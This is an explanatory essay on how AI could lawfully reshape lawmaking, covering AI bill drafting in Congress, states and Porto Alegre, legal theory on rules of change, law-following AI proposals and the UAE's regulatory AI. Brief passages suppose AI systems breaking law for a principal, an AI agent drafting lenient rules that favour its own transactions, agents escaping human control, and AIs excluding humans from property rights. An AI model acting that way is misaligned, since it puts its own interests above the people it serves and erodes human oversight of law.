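# How AI systems could lawfully reshape legislatures and courts

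## How laws are made, and what it means for power over them to move

Lawmaking means writing, enacting, interpreting and changing the rules that courts and officials enforce. AI systems now take part in this work. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists a Brazilian city government that used AI to draft legislation in 2023, a plan by the United Arab Emirates to do so nationally, and American federal judges who have used AI to research case law and draft opinions. Such uses raise the question of whether power over the law could shift from people to AI systems, or become concentrated in very few people, without anyone acting illegally.

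Here, lawmaking power means the ability to settle what the law says by writing, enacting, interpreting or changing it. It consists of formal authority and effective influence, which often belong to different people. Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, which a legislator exercises by voting and a judge by signing a ruling. Effective influence is the effect an actor has on a decision, with or without formal authority. For example, an aide who writes a minister's bill may greatly influence it without having any formal authority over it.

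### The path of a bill

The United States Congress makes a convenient example. Other legislatures differ in their details, but most bills anywhere go through roughly the same stages.

A law begins as a proposal, and anyone may make one. *Bills and Laws*, the Oregon Legislature's guide for the public, says that an idea for a law "can come from anyone". In Congress, citizens, interest groups, federal agencies and the White House all suggest legislation and may also help draft it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the research arm of Congress. Only a member of the House or Senate may introduce a bill, according to the Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), but the member need not have written it. Members and their staff typically consult nonpartisan attorneys in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office, who help put the idea into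 legislative language. These attorneys have no vote, but they do have influence, because the outcome of a later court case may depend on a single definition.

The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides which of the many bills it receives will get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, industries and interest groups give their views, though a bill can advance without one. At a meeting called a markup, members vote on amendments and can replace the whole text. Lobbyists hold no formal authority in this process, but they can shape a bill from start to finish through persuasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Sources of Legislative Proposals* describes how lobby groups supply proposals and press for action on them, and how some also work to keep measures off the agenda.

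Formal authority is most visible in voting. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually accommodates the President's position earlier on, which gives the President influence over the steps before the signature. Members don't have to show that they have read a bill before voting on it. Most bills that reach the House floor go through "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority to pass the bill.

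After a statute is enacted, people disagree about what it means, and judges settle the disagreement. Only the judge has the authority to sign the ruling, but the parties' lawyers and the judge's clerks may supply most of its reasoning. If legislators dislike the result, they can amend the statute by putting a new bill through the same process.

### What makes a text law

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) gave the most influential modern account of why a text produced by such a process counts as law. He separated primary rules, which tell people how to behave (do not steal, pay this tax), from secondary rules, which are rules about rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes Hart as writing that secondary rules specify how primary rules may be "conclusively ascertained, introduced, eliminated, varied".

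Rules of change are a legal system's secondary rules for making, amending and repealing laws. One example is the requirement that both chambers of Congress pass the same text. The rule of recognition is the test officials use to decide which rules count as law. In the United States, according to Pomona College's *Primary and secondary rules*, officials recognise as law the rules that Congress passes and the President signs. Hart added rules of adjudication, under which courts settle disputes about what the law requires.

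The rule of recognition does not rest on any higher law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that it exists only because officials practise it, by appealing to it when they argue about what binds them. On Hart's account, a legal system exists where people generally obey the valid rules and officials accept the secondary rules as common standards for their own conduct. Ordinary people may do no more than passively comply, and Hart saw the danger that law can then become remote from the life of a society. By Hart's test, a legal system could also keep functioning properly while neither officials nor citizens had much to do with what its laws contained.

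A rule is legally valid because of its source, not its merits, though philosophers still argue over whether morality helps determine what the law is. Kolt points out that some legal theory grounds the legitimacy of legal institutions in their human origins, but legitimacy is different from validity. American courts do not consider who wrote a bill when deciding whether it became law. In the leading case, *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that once the presiding officers of both houses have signed a bill and the President has approved it, its authentication as a law is "complete and unimpeachable". A litigant may not use the chambers' journals to show that they passed a different text.

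In a case that the D.C. Circuit (2007) decided, the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that a statute was void because the House and Senate had not passed the same text. The trial court held that *Marshall Field* foreclosed the claim, and the appeals court agreed. Some states are less strict. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Young v. Galloway* (1945) describes a rule under which the state's courts refuse to recognise an act if the journals affirmatively show that it did not pass. Even there, the dispute is about whether the act passed, so a clause gets the same treatment whether a senator, a lobbyist or a piece of software wrote it.

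### Law-following AI and what it leaves open

One proposed safeguard against dangerous AI is to build systems that refuse to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. A law-following AI works loyally for its principal, the person who instructs it, but is designed to obey the law even when its user or owner wants otherwise. An "AI henchman", by contrast, is equally loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves its principal's interests. *Law-Following AI* does not call for perfect obedience to every law, and it would let such systems take some legal risk. It argues that the case for law-following AI is strongest where AI agents do the work of government officials.

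AI systems currently have no laws to follow, because legal duties fall on persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to obey the law with telling a cow to. The proposed solution is a new legal category, the "legal actor". The law would treat an AI agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without granting it any rights. This stops short of legal personality, which is the capacity to hold both rights and duties in one's own name. The argument for the new category is that an entity can have duties without rights. Children have legal protections and fewer duties than adults, so another entity could equally have duties and no protections, provided it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spanish law, which already has a category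 of entities without legal personality.

A simpler option is a legal fiction, in which courts could say that an AI broke the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe objects that the comparison will fit less well once AI agents copy themselves or deal with hundreds of people at once, and that it cannot cover laws written only for AI. Other critics think the legal-actor idea does not go far enough. At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, some participants argued that a fair ruling on whether an AI had violated a duty might require giving it a right to counsel or to appeal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, concede that this "seems correct", though they expect that AI agents could get by with far fewer rights than most legal persons.

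If the design works, a law-following AI would not bribe a legislator or threaten a judge. It could still draft a bill, argue for it to every member of a committee, and later help a judge interpret it, wherever the law lets software do these things. The system would obey the law as it stands, but the rules of change allow that law to be different next year, so it is unclear what its obedience secures.

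The question matters because O'Keefe and colleagues' defence of law as the standard weakens as the human part in lawmaking shrinks. They prefer law to values that AI companies pick for themselves. In a republic, they argue, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values because elected representatives must broadly agree to it and independent courts check it. Their article lists some neighbouring problems as unsolved: AI agents might find and exploit gaps in the law before lawmakers can close them, a single district judge might change the law for every law-following AI at once, and in an autocracy such systems could become tools of repression. Kolt describes the general problem, calling it "dizzyingly circular" to steer AI agents through institutions that AI agents themselves help to build. An AI agent that helps write the rules that apply to it could, for example, draft lenient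 cryptocurrency regulations that ease its own transactions.

Others see an advantage in the fact that law can be changed. A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 1* argued that if an AI system misjudges what people want, people can change the rules it follows. The economist Robin Hanson has claimed that law is the best protection humans have against superintelligent machines, a view that the essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines with some sympathy. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AI systems might uphold property rights among themselves and leave humans out, much as humans never respected the property of dodos. The disagreement is partly about how powerful AI will become. But both optimistic arguments hold only if the law keeps protecting people, and that depends on who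 can change it.

### Four questions about any shift in lawmaking power

AI could affect lawmaking through many channels, from bill-drafting software to votes for digital minds (AI systems whose interests are assumed to matter morally). These channels can be compared using four questions.

1. Is every step legal today? Some channels are open now. Others would need a new statute or a constitutional amendment first, and then the people who can pass or block that change have a chance to stop it.

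2. Which part of lawmaking power moves? It may be the writing, enacting, interpreting or changing of law, and it may be effective influence alone or formal authority too. An AI system that drafts a tax bill has influence over the writing. A statute that let the system set the tax rate would be delegation, a transfer by law of the authority itself.

3. Does the power move to AI systems, or to the people who control them? Kolt keeps these outcomes apart when discussing enforcement: companies or authoritarian governments might direct AI agents to suit themselves, or humans might lose control and the agents might direct their powers on their own. A rough test is whether anyone steers the output. If a company tunes its model to favour certain wording and legislatures adopt that wording, the company has gained influence. If the wording reflects tendencies that nobody chose and nobody corrects,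 then lawmakers have lost influence and no other person has gained it.

4. How hard is it to reverse? Repealing a statute takes the same steps as passing one, and groups that benefit from it will try to keep repeal off the agenda. Some lawful transfers are beyond the reach of those who made them. The British Parliament lawfully enacted Canada's constitution of 1982, yet a British attempt to repeal it now would, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, have no legal effect in Canada.

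### A clause that nobody studied

Suppose a member of the House wants to fund rural clinics. An aide asks an AI system for a draft, and one of the draft's twelve sections defines an "eligible clinic" as one open at least five days a week. Nobody asked for that condition. The aide skims the text, the member introduces it, and the committee sends it to the floor without a hearing. The House passes it under suspension of the rules, the Senate passes the same text without debate, and the President signs it. A year later, a clinic that opens four days a week loses its grant and sues.

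The clinic will lose if its only argument is that a machine wrote the clause and no legislator studied it. A member introduced the bill, both chambers passed identical text and the President signed it, so the bill satisfied the rules of change. In federal court, the presiding officers' signatures are conclusive proof that the bill passed. A court that followed Oregon's rule could consult the journals, but would find that the bill passed in the regular way. The clinic might do better by arguing about what "open" means, or arguing that the condition is unconstitutional, but it could make either argument against a clause written by a lobbyist.

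Every step was legal, and formal authority stayed where it was. Any member could have voted no, and each stage had human sign-off, meaning that a person with formal authority approved a text that an AI produced. But effective influence over one definition moved away from the aide and the member, who could have used it and did not. Who gained that influence, if anyone, depends on facts that the statute book does not record. If the five-day condition was a stray pattern from the model's training data, nobody gained it. If the vendor had set up the system to favour large clinics, the vendor gained it, and the clause would read exactly the same. Congress can delete the condition at any time, but someone must first notice it and then get another bill through both chambers and past the President.

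Legislators have always voted for clauses they did not read, written by staff or lobbyists they never met, which is a good reason not to make much of a single case. One difference with AI is scale. Kolt expects AI agents for different legal tasks to run mostly on a handful of underlying models, so the system that drafts a clause and the system that helps a judge interpret it may share the same tendencies. Congress could repeal any one of these steps, so the worry about lawful change is that many of them could add up.

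## AI systems that write the text of bills

Drafting a bill gives influence over what the law contains, but not the authority to enact it. Legislators can rewrite or reject a draft, but if the bill passes, any choice they left unchanged becomes law along with their own. An AI system that drafts a bill does work that an aide or a Legislative Counsel attorney would otherwise do. Its influence depends on how many choices the draft contains and how many of them a person later examines.

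### How a drafter shapes a law

A legislator may ask only for a bill that helps households pay for insulation, leaving the drafter to decide what form the help takes. Wade Ballou, who headed the House Office of the Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, expects AI to miss nuances such as whether money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant", according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). The choice determines who benefits. A $1,000 deduction saves $370 for a household in the 37% tax bracket and $120 for one in the 12% bracket. A $1,000 credit is worth the same to both if they owe at least that much tax, and a grant can also reach households that owe none.

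Definitions matter as much and are easier to overlook. They can exclude people without anyone having to argue for it. For example, a bill that defines a "state" as one of the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* attributes this example to a person who works with the office. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes an earlier dispute over the same word. The Affordable Care Act offered subsidies for health insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State", and opponents argued that this excluded people who used the federal exchange. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2015 and put coverage for more than 7 million people at risk.

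A bill's defaults determine what happens when nobody acts. A grant programme with no end date runs until Congress repeals it, while one with a five-year limit lapses unless Congress renews it. An exception takes some people out of a rule that covers everyone else, and an omission can do the same by accident. Sanders and Schneier imagine an insurance bill that repeatedly lists the same disasters but leaves one out of a single list, a slip they think AI could catch. Altaf Uddin, the Kansas Legislature's chief information technology officer, points out in KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* that adding or dropping a "not" can change how people interpret a bill.

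Congress once tried to settle such questions before anyone wrote the text. For much of the postwar period, its main tax drafter was Ward Hussey of the House Legislative Counsel's office. According to TaxProf Blog, members and staff first discussed a proposal as a concept, and Hussey then questioned the staff closely about its consequences and the alternatives before he began to write. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee began requiring legislative language before a markup. Outside groups submitted more proposals, and drafting spread beyond the one or two people who had dominated it. Control over statutory wording was already moving away from expert drafters when chatbots arrived.

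A chatbot can now turn a one-line idea into a complete bill without anyone asking the staff whether they want a credit or a grant, though it could also be made to ask such questions itself. TaxProf Blog suggests that offices might recover some of Hussey's method by using AI in repeated rounds of questions and revisions, but lawmakers would have to choose to work that way.

### From demonstrations to everyday use

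The earliest uses were partly publicity. On January 26, 2023, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution supporting more attention to AI in Congress. He had told ChatGPT to write it as Ted Lieu, and his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the prompt. The resolution would not have changed any law even if the House had adopted it. It went to the science committee the same day, and ProPublica's *H.RES.66* (2023) lists no action after that. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the California Legislature adopted an AI-drafted resolution later that year, but it too was a statement of intent, in this case to examine and regulate AI.

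A binding law followed in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in October 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the municipal water department charging property owners for a new meter when someone steals the old one. The prompt was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), and Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* reports that the text took 15 seconds to produce. According to an Associated Press story in The Independent, Rosário put the text before 35 colleagues unchanged, without telling them where it came from. They passed it unanimously, the mayor approved it, and it came into force on November 23. Rosário revealed only then that ChatGPT had written it, and said the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed this earlier.

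People approved the ordinance at every stage without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. How much ChatGPT influenced the law is harder to judge. Rosário's prompt had already settled the main question of who pays for a stolen meter, but the finished text also included suggestions from ChatGPT, according to Global Voices, and the council enacted those too. The bill was at least on a simple subject, and any member could have read and understood it.

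American legislators have also used chatbots for parts of ordinary bills. Ro Khanna did so in the US House in 2023, Clyde Vanel used an AI model for a New York bill on rental agreements the same year, and Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT in 2024 for part of an Arizona bill on political deepfakes. All three disclosed it, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). State of the Art, a newsletter on legislative technology, reports that the share of legislative staff who said they used AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025 in surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures. These figures cover every kind of use, including research and correspondence. The people who ran the survey think the true share is higher because some staff will not admit to using AI.

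By 2026 drafting with AI had become routine in at least some congressional offices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* quotes a Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot, for which the House had bought 6,000 licences. That summer the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that still contained a chatbot's time stamp. Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself, and that "most staff use it".

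State lawmakers differ in how much they use AI to draft bills. The Kansas lawmakers who spoke to KMUW in 2026 used chatbots to summarise bills, find similar laws in other states and prepare remarks, but none described using them to draft bill text. They did describe the pressure that makes the tools attractive, as the Kansas House had voted on 113 bills in two days that February. In South Dakota, Representative Scott Odenbach has asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for first drafts of bills, but could not remember which ones. Representative Kent Roe runs every bill through Grok to refine it, according to *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026).

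Roe checks the answers by asking the same question ten times, and concludes that the tool is working if nine answers are much alike. This would catch random errors, but a model that has learned a wrong rule, or that tends to define "state" too narrowly, will give the same answer ten times. Another South Dakota member, John Hughes, told a committee that he was "astounded" by what Grok had made of a property tax bill that Hughes had drafted. The committee rejected the bill that morning. Hughes is a lawyer, but not one who usually works on property tax. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, seems most likely when the text is polished and the field is unfamiliar to the reader.

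### The lawyers who check the drafts

In Congress, much of the checking falls to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. In Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026), eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office described growing strain from AI-written proposals, many full of errors. The office's workload was already heavy. It prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025). Members introduced 10,564 bills in that time, so about two-thirds of the bill drafts were not introduced.

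Together these make 51,978 documents. Burke lists 68 attorneys in the office for the second year of the 118th Congress, which works out to about 764 documents each over two years. With 250 working days in a year, each attorney had to finish roughly three documents every two days, or one every five hours. The Next Web reports 78 attorneys, which would mean about 666 documents each, but that headcount is from the next Congress.

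The five-hour average covers documents of very different lengths. Many amendments are a few lines long, while the defence bill for 2025 left committee at 1,008 pages and attracted more than 1,387 amendments. The five hours also include talking with members' staff and training new colleagues. Five hours is plenty for a two-page bill but not much for a 40-page draft from a chatbot, because the attorney must check each definition and citation and also find out which provisions the member actually wanted. One person who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers take longer to fix AI-drafted legislation than they would to draft it from scratch.

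It is much less clear whether AI has also increased the number of requests. Burke told Congress in 2025 that requests had risen by 72%, from 3,271 to 5,623, but this compared only the first 60 days of the new Congress with the first 60 days of the previous one. Some later coverage omitted that detail, and Gizmodo presented the 72% as the rise for 2025. According to The Next Web, Burke's March 2026 testimony covered the first 13 months of the Congress and showed a rise of just 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239.

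Both figures can be right, since the 13 months include the 60 days. If the two counts cover the same kinds of request, subtracting the 60-day count leaves 18,708 requests for the rest of the earlier period and 17,616 for the rest of the later one, a fall of about 6%. Offices would then have sent a burst of requests at the start of the Congress and slightly fewer than their predecessors after that. This pattern does not suggest that requests keep rising as more staff use chatbots. The longer trend doesn't point to AI either. House members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015–2016 and 9,709 in 2021–2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022.

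The better evidence of an AI effect is therefore about how long each draft takes. It comes mostly from interviews, some of them anonymous, and nobody has published a count of AI-written drafts or of the hours spent on them. Burke was more cautious than the adviser, testifying in 2026 that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it, and that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

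The office has grown to meet the demand, from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, but their average experience has fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1. Experts in a field of law must train the newcomers while still drafting in that field. To save time, Burke's office has also created a "formatting only" track, which puts a client's existing text into the proper form without legal review. This frees the attorneys for members who want their help, but it also lets a member introduce a correctly formatted bill from a chatbot when no attorney has considered what the bill would do.

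South Dakota has a firmer check, because the legal staff of its Legislative Research Council review every bill before it reaches the legislature's list. The council's head, John McCullough, told Hult that he once asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue and it cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he challenged the citation, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, which has no such law either.

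Errors like this reflect the tools people were using in early and mid-2026, often general-purpose chatbots with no connection to an official database of statutes, so they are poor evidence of what later systems will do. Software can easily catch invented citations. The House already has a program, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would alter the US Code and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. Better tools could spare the lawyers much of this repair work. But even a flawless draft contains policy choices, such as whether to offer a credit or a grant, and reviewers who find no mistakes have less reason to examine those choices closely.

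### Whether the bills themselves have changed

In 2026 the economics writer Nicholas Decker looked for signs in proposed bills that AI drafting was changing policy, and found none. The study, *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the whole Congressional Record and every bill proposed in the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text. Pangram classified a quarter of the Record's documents from the latest three months as AI-generated. Most of these were ceremonial. Pangram flagged 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written tributes and comments that members add to the Record, as largely AI-written, but only 3% of floor speeches.

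Decker then had Anthropic's model Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was on economic issues, social issues, spending, the scope of the federal government and partisanship. The ratings agreed well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard scale that places members from left to right by their votes. Within both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than the rest, by about 30% of the gap between the parties, even after Decker allowed for each member's own ideology. Bills showed a smaller effect, which seemed to come from resolutions and not from substantive legislation. Decker puts it down to the models' writing style and to which texts staff choose to write with AI. Members who used AI were no more productive once Decker had accounted for how productive they were before. (Decker also reported that staff carry the habit of using AI from office to office, but withdrew this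 after finding an error in the analysis.)

This is reasonable evidence against a large partisan shift, but it is little help in judging the kind of influence a drafter has. A rating of how liberal a bill is would hardly change if the bill defined "state" so as to leave out Washington DC, or offered a deduction where the member would have preferred a grant. Pangram can also miss AI drafting, because Decker examined bills as members proposed them, often after Legislative Counsel had rewritten the text. If an attorney reworded a chatbot's draft but kept its structure and conditions, Pangram might well classify the bill as human-written.

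Using Claude as the judge is another weakness, because staff also draft with Claude, and a model may fail to detect a slant it shares. A reader from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI use in legislatures, objected that the number of bills is a poor measure of productivity and misses effects on oversight, legislative quality and work for constituents. Decker calls the study a first pass. It covers proposals, not enacted laws, for which there is even less evidence. According to The Next Web, no bill that either chamber has voted on is known to have been written entirely by AI, but this is weak reassurance because staff tend not to disclose that they use it.

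### Model bills and more detailed laws

Long before chatbots, legislators borrowed text from model bills, which interest groups write for legislators in any number of states to introduce as their own. Sanders and Schneier describe research that compared state bills with one another and with lobbyists' model legislation, and found that legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most. Part-time legislators with no staff need help writing bills, and lobbyists provide it for free in the hope of shaping the result.

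Chatbots could make legislators less dependent on lobbyists. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat, and AI summaries showed her where to look. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, used AI tools to compare how states protect the data they hold. The tools led her to a California law, and she consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, before introducing a version of it. In both cases, a legislator with few resources got help that might otherwise have come from a lobbyist, and she still decided the policy herself.

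The dependence may also just move to the AI company. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue reports Priestley's concern that a company could tune its model to produce drafts that suit its interests, above all in laws about AI, but gives no example of a company doing this. When Priestley asked a model about the dangers of AI, it answered more frankly than she had expected. That is mildly encouraging, though a company seeking to influence legislation would gain more from a convenient definition of "developer" than from a chatbot that denies AI is risky.

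A condition that an AI company had its chatbot add to bills would be harder to detect than a lobby group's model bill. When ten states copy a lobby group's text, a journalist can compare the bills, see the match and look for the author. Ten legislators who ask a chatbot for a bill may get ten different wordings that all contain the same condition. A comparison of phrases would miss it, and even someone who spotted it could not easily tell whether the company had put it there or the model had learned it from older statutes. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models learn from existing laws, so their drafts may conform to past practice even where lawmakers would like to depart from it.

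Sanders and Schneier are more interested in a different transfer of power, from the executive to the legislature. The agency that carries out a statute decides the details the statute leaves vague, so a more specific statute leaves the agency less to decide. American legislators have growing reasons to be specific. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that major legislation was 65% more complex when different parties held Congress and the presidency, presumably because Congress did not trust the other party's officials with the details. In 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

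On this account, the labour of writing such laws has held Congress back, and AI removes much of that labour. A model can draft text on subjects as different as crop machinery and street lighting and can keep track of thousands of pages, so a small staff could write detailed law on many subjects at once. Sanders and Schneier conclude that legislatures will use AI to take discretion away from the executive, and that they can do so without changing any rule of procedure. They consider the risks of AI-written law "not dramatically different from what we endure today".

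The argument is plausible about the executive, although, as they acknowledge, politicians often prefer a vague law because it leaves hard decisions, and the blame for them, to somebody else. It is weaker about what legislators gain. When an agency sets the income limit for a benefit, officials choose it, often after a required public consultation. If a chatbot writes the limit into page 300 of a bill and no member notices, the legislature gains formal authority over the limit, but the actual influence goes to whoever or whatever produced the number. The limit is also harder to correct, since an agency can amend its own regulation but a change to a statute has to pass both chambers. Detailed drafting therefore strengthens legislators only to the extent that someone working for them reads the details. In the House, that job falls to a few dozen lawyers with about five hours for each document.

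### What the rules require

McQue reports that no regulation limits using AI to write laws or requires a person to draft them. Kansas has no guidelines for legislators' use of chatbots, and South Dakota's Legislative Research Council has no formal policy on generative AI. Most other states had no official policy for legislative staff in August 2025, according to Pluribus News (2025).

US House guidance forbids staff to use AI for "finalizing legislation", so a chatbot may help write a bill but a person must finish it. Staff who break the House's AI rules could in theory face dismissal or even prison, but most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. The House restrictions listed in the Post's article do not include a duty to disclose that AI drafted a bill. Some members of Congress have set stricter rules for their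 own offices. Senator Elissa Slotkin, for instance, lets staff use AI to streamline their work but not to generate final products, and carries out unannounced checks.

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Any law made by replacing human decisions with AI would be invalid. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, and Krell does not propose an outright ban on AI drafting. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval. Federal courts, by contrast, do not consider who wrote a bill.

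Krell did not explain to NPR who would decide whether AI had replaced human judgment, or how. Calo thinks any such law must be very precise about what it forbids and to whom it applies. Porto Alegre's ordinance would be hard to classify. Rosário chose the policy and wrote the prompt, ChatGPT wrote every word of the bill and added suggestions, and 36 councillors were free to vote against it. A court could find that people made the decision, because they chose the aim and cast the votes, or that AI made it, because nobody changed the text. The court would face the same question if a lobbyist used a chatbot to write a bill and the legislator sponsoring it contributed only a signature.

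## Handing rule-making itself to an AI system

ChatGPT wrote Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance, but the councillors' votes made it law. A government delegates rule-making to an AI system when it gives the system's output legal force in advance, so that the text binds people without a vote or any other new decision by someone in authority. The effect is nearly the same when officials must still sign off but approve whatever reaches them, because they no longer choose what the rules contain.

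Legislatures already delegate rule-making to agencies, whose regulations bind people much as statutes do. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and issue a final rule. Governments that want AI to help make rules, and not only draft bills, have mostly started with agency regulations.

### From proposals to binding commands

The possible arrangements differ in what turns an AI system's text into law, and so in what people must do to stop a bad rule.

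| Arrangement | What makes the AI's text binding | How people can stop a bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An official adopts it | The official declines to adopt it |
| Default approval | A deadline passes without an objection | An official objects in time |
| Self-updating standard | An existing law adopts every new version | The legislature changes that law, or someone corrects the system |
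| AI rule-maker | The AI system issues it | The legislature overrides the rule or takes back the authority |

A government could give an AI system any of four degrees of power over, for example, fertiliser use near rivers. If the system only makes proposals, it recommends a limit and the environment minister decides whether to adopt it. With default approval, the system's limit binds farmers after 14 days unless the minister objects. With a self-updating standard, a statute requires farmers to obey whatever limit the system currently publishes, and the system revises it every month from river data. An AI rule-maker would have authority over river pollution in general, and could choose to regulate fertiliser or something else.

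Governments already use default approval and self-updating standards without any AI. Many regulations made by British ministers stand unless either House of Parliament votes them down, usually within 40 days, and the House of Commons last did so in 1979. Parliament keeps its formal authority under this procedure, but whoever writes the text has most of the influence because objecting takes effort. In the United States, Social Security benefits rise each year with a price index, without a vote in Congress. This self-updating is mild because Congress chose the formula and anyone can recalculate the increase. If a statute adopted the monthly output of a complex model, legislators would be much less able to predict what they had enacted.

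### The Emirati system

In April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes a system that will connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. It is meant to track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy, follow legislation abroad, find gaps and inconsistencies, and regularly suggest updates.

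The government also expects the system to accelerate the legislative process "by up to 70 percent". This is a forecast of speed, though some outlets misreported it as the share of lawmaking that AI would automate. The forecast is vague. If it means 70% less time, a ten-month process would take three months, and if it means working 70% faster, the same process would take about six. The government expects to save time in research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. People examine a text and decide whether to adopt it during the last two stages, so some of the gain could come from less human scrutiny.

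Emirati officials have said repeatedly that people will stay in charge. Human legislators will approve and issue regulations, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The Cabinet's General Secretariat wrote a January 2026 white paper with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a company in the Emirati technology group G42. The paper proposes a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's regulatory system that would suggest amendments and simulate their effects. Humans will decide "at every critical point", according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said at the World Economic Forum that authority "must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi*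 (2026).

Formally, the system only makes proposals. But the government wants to connect it directly to government databases so that it can enforce new rules immediately and make compliance automatic. An official who approved a flawed amendment would then have little time to notice the flaw before it affected people.

The system was still under development in late 2026. On November 20, Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported that Al Hammadi hoped to open it the following year to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists, with specialists reviewing its drafts. The 70% figure was still a target. None of these official accounts names a law that the system has drafted. Al Hammadi has also said that the government updated 90% of federal legislation, but that work came before the AI system, so it is not evidence of what the system can do.

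A federal decree-law issued in December 2026 settles more of the legal position. Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* reports that federal bodies may now use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without amendments to each law that governs them. The decree-law also provides that using AI never counts as a transfer or delegation of a body's powers. AI systems may analyse and recommend but not exercise discretion. TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* lists a further duty to tell people when AI played a material role in a decision that legally affects them.

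Writing a new regulation is almost entirely discretionary, so the decree-law seems to limit AI to making proposals wherever a federal body makes rules. The decree-law can settle which officials hold formal authority, but it can't ensure that they use their own judgment. Al Amir reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that in September 2026 the Cabinet approved 32 AI assistants to analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers. A minister could therefore receive a draft from one AI system and a favourable assessment of it from another.

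If the project shifts influence, the Cabinet would probably gain first. The office belongs to the Cabinet's secretariat, and the Cabinet will write the detailed rules on how federal bodies use AI. The country's parliament, the Federal National Council, has a mainly advisory role in legislation and could do little to stop this. PwC and Presight may also gain some influence if they help build the system. A shift of power to the AI itself is further off while ministers can still reject its drafts and have reason to read them.

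### Gemini in Washington and a pilot in Virginia

The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini is less elaborate, but it covers rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. In December 2025 the department demonstrated the drafting to more than 100 employees. One attendee told ProPublica that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." After the demonstration, he said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

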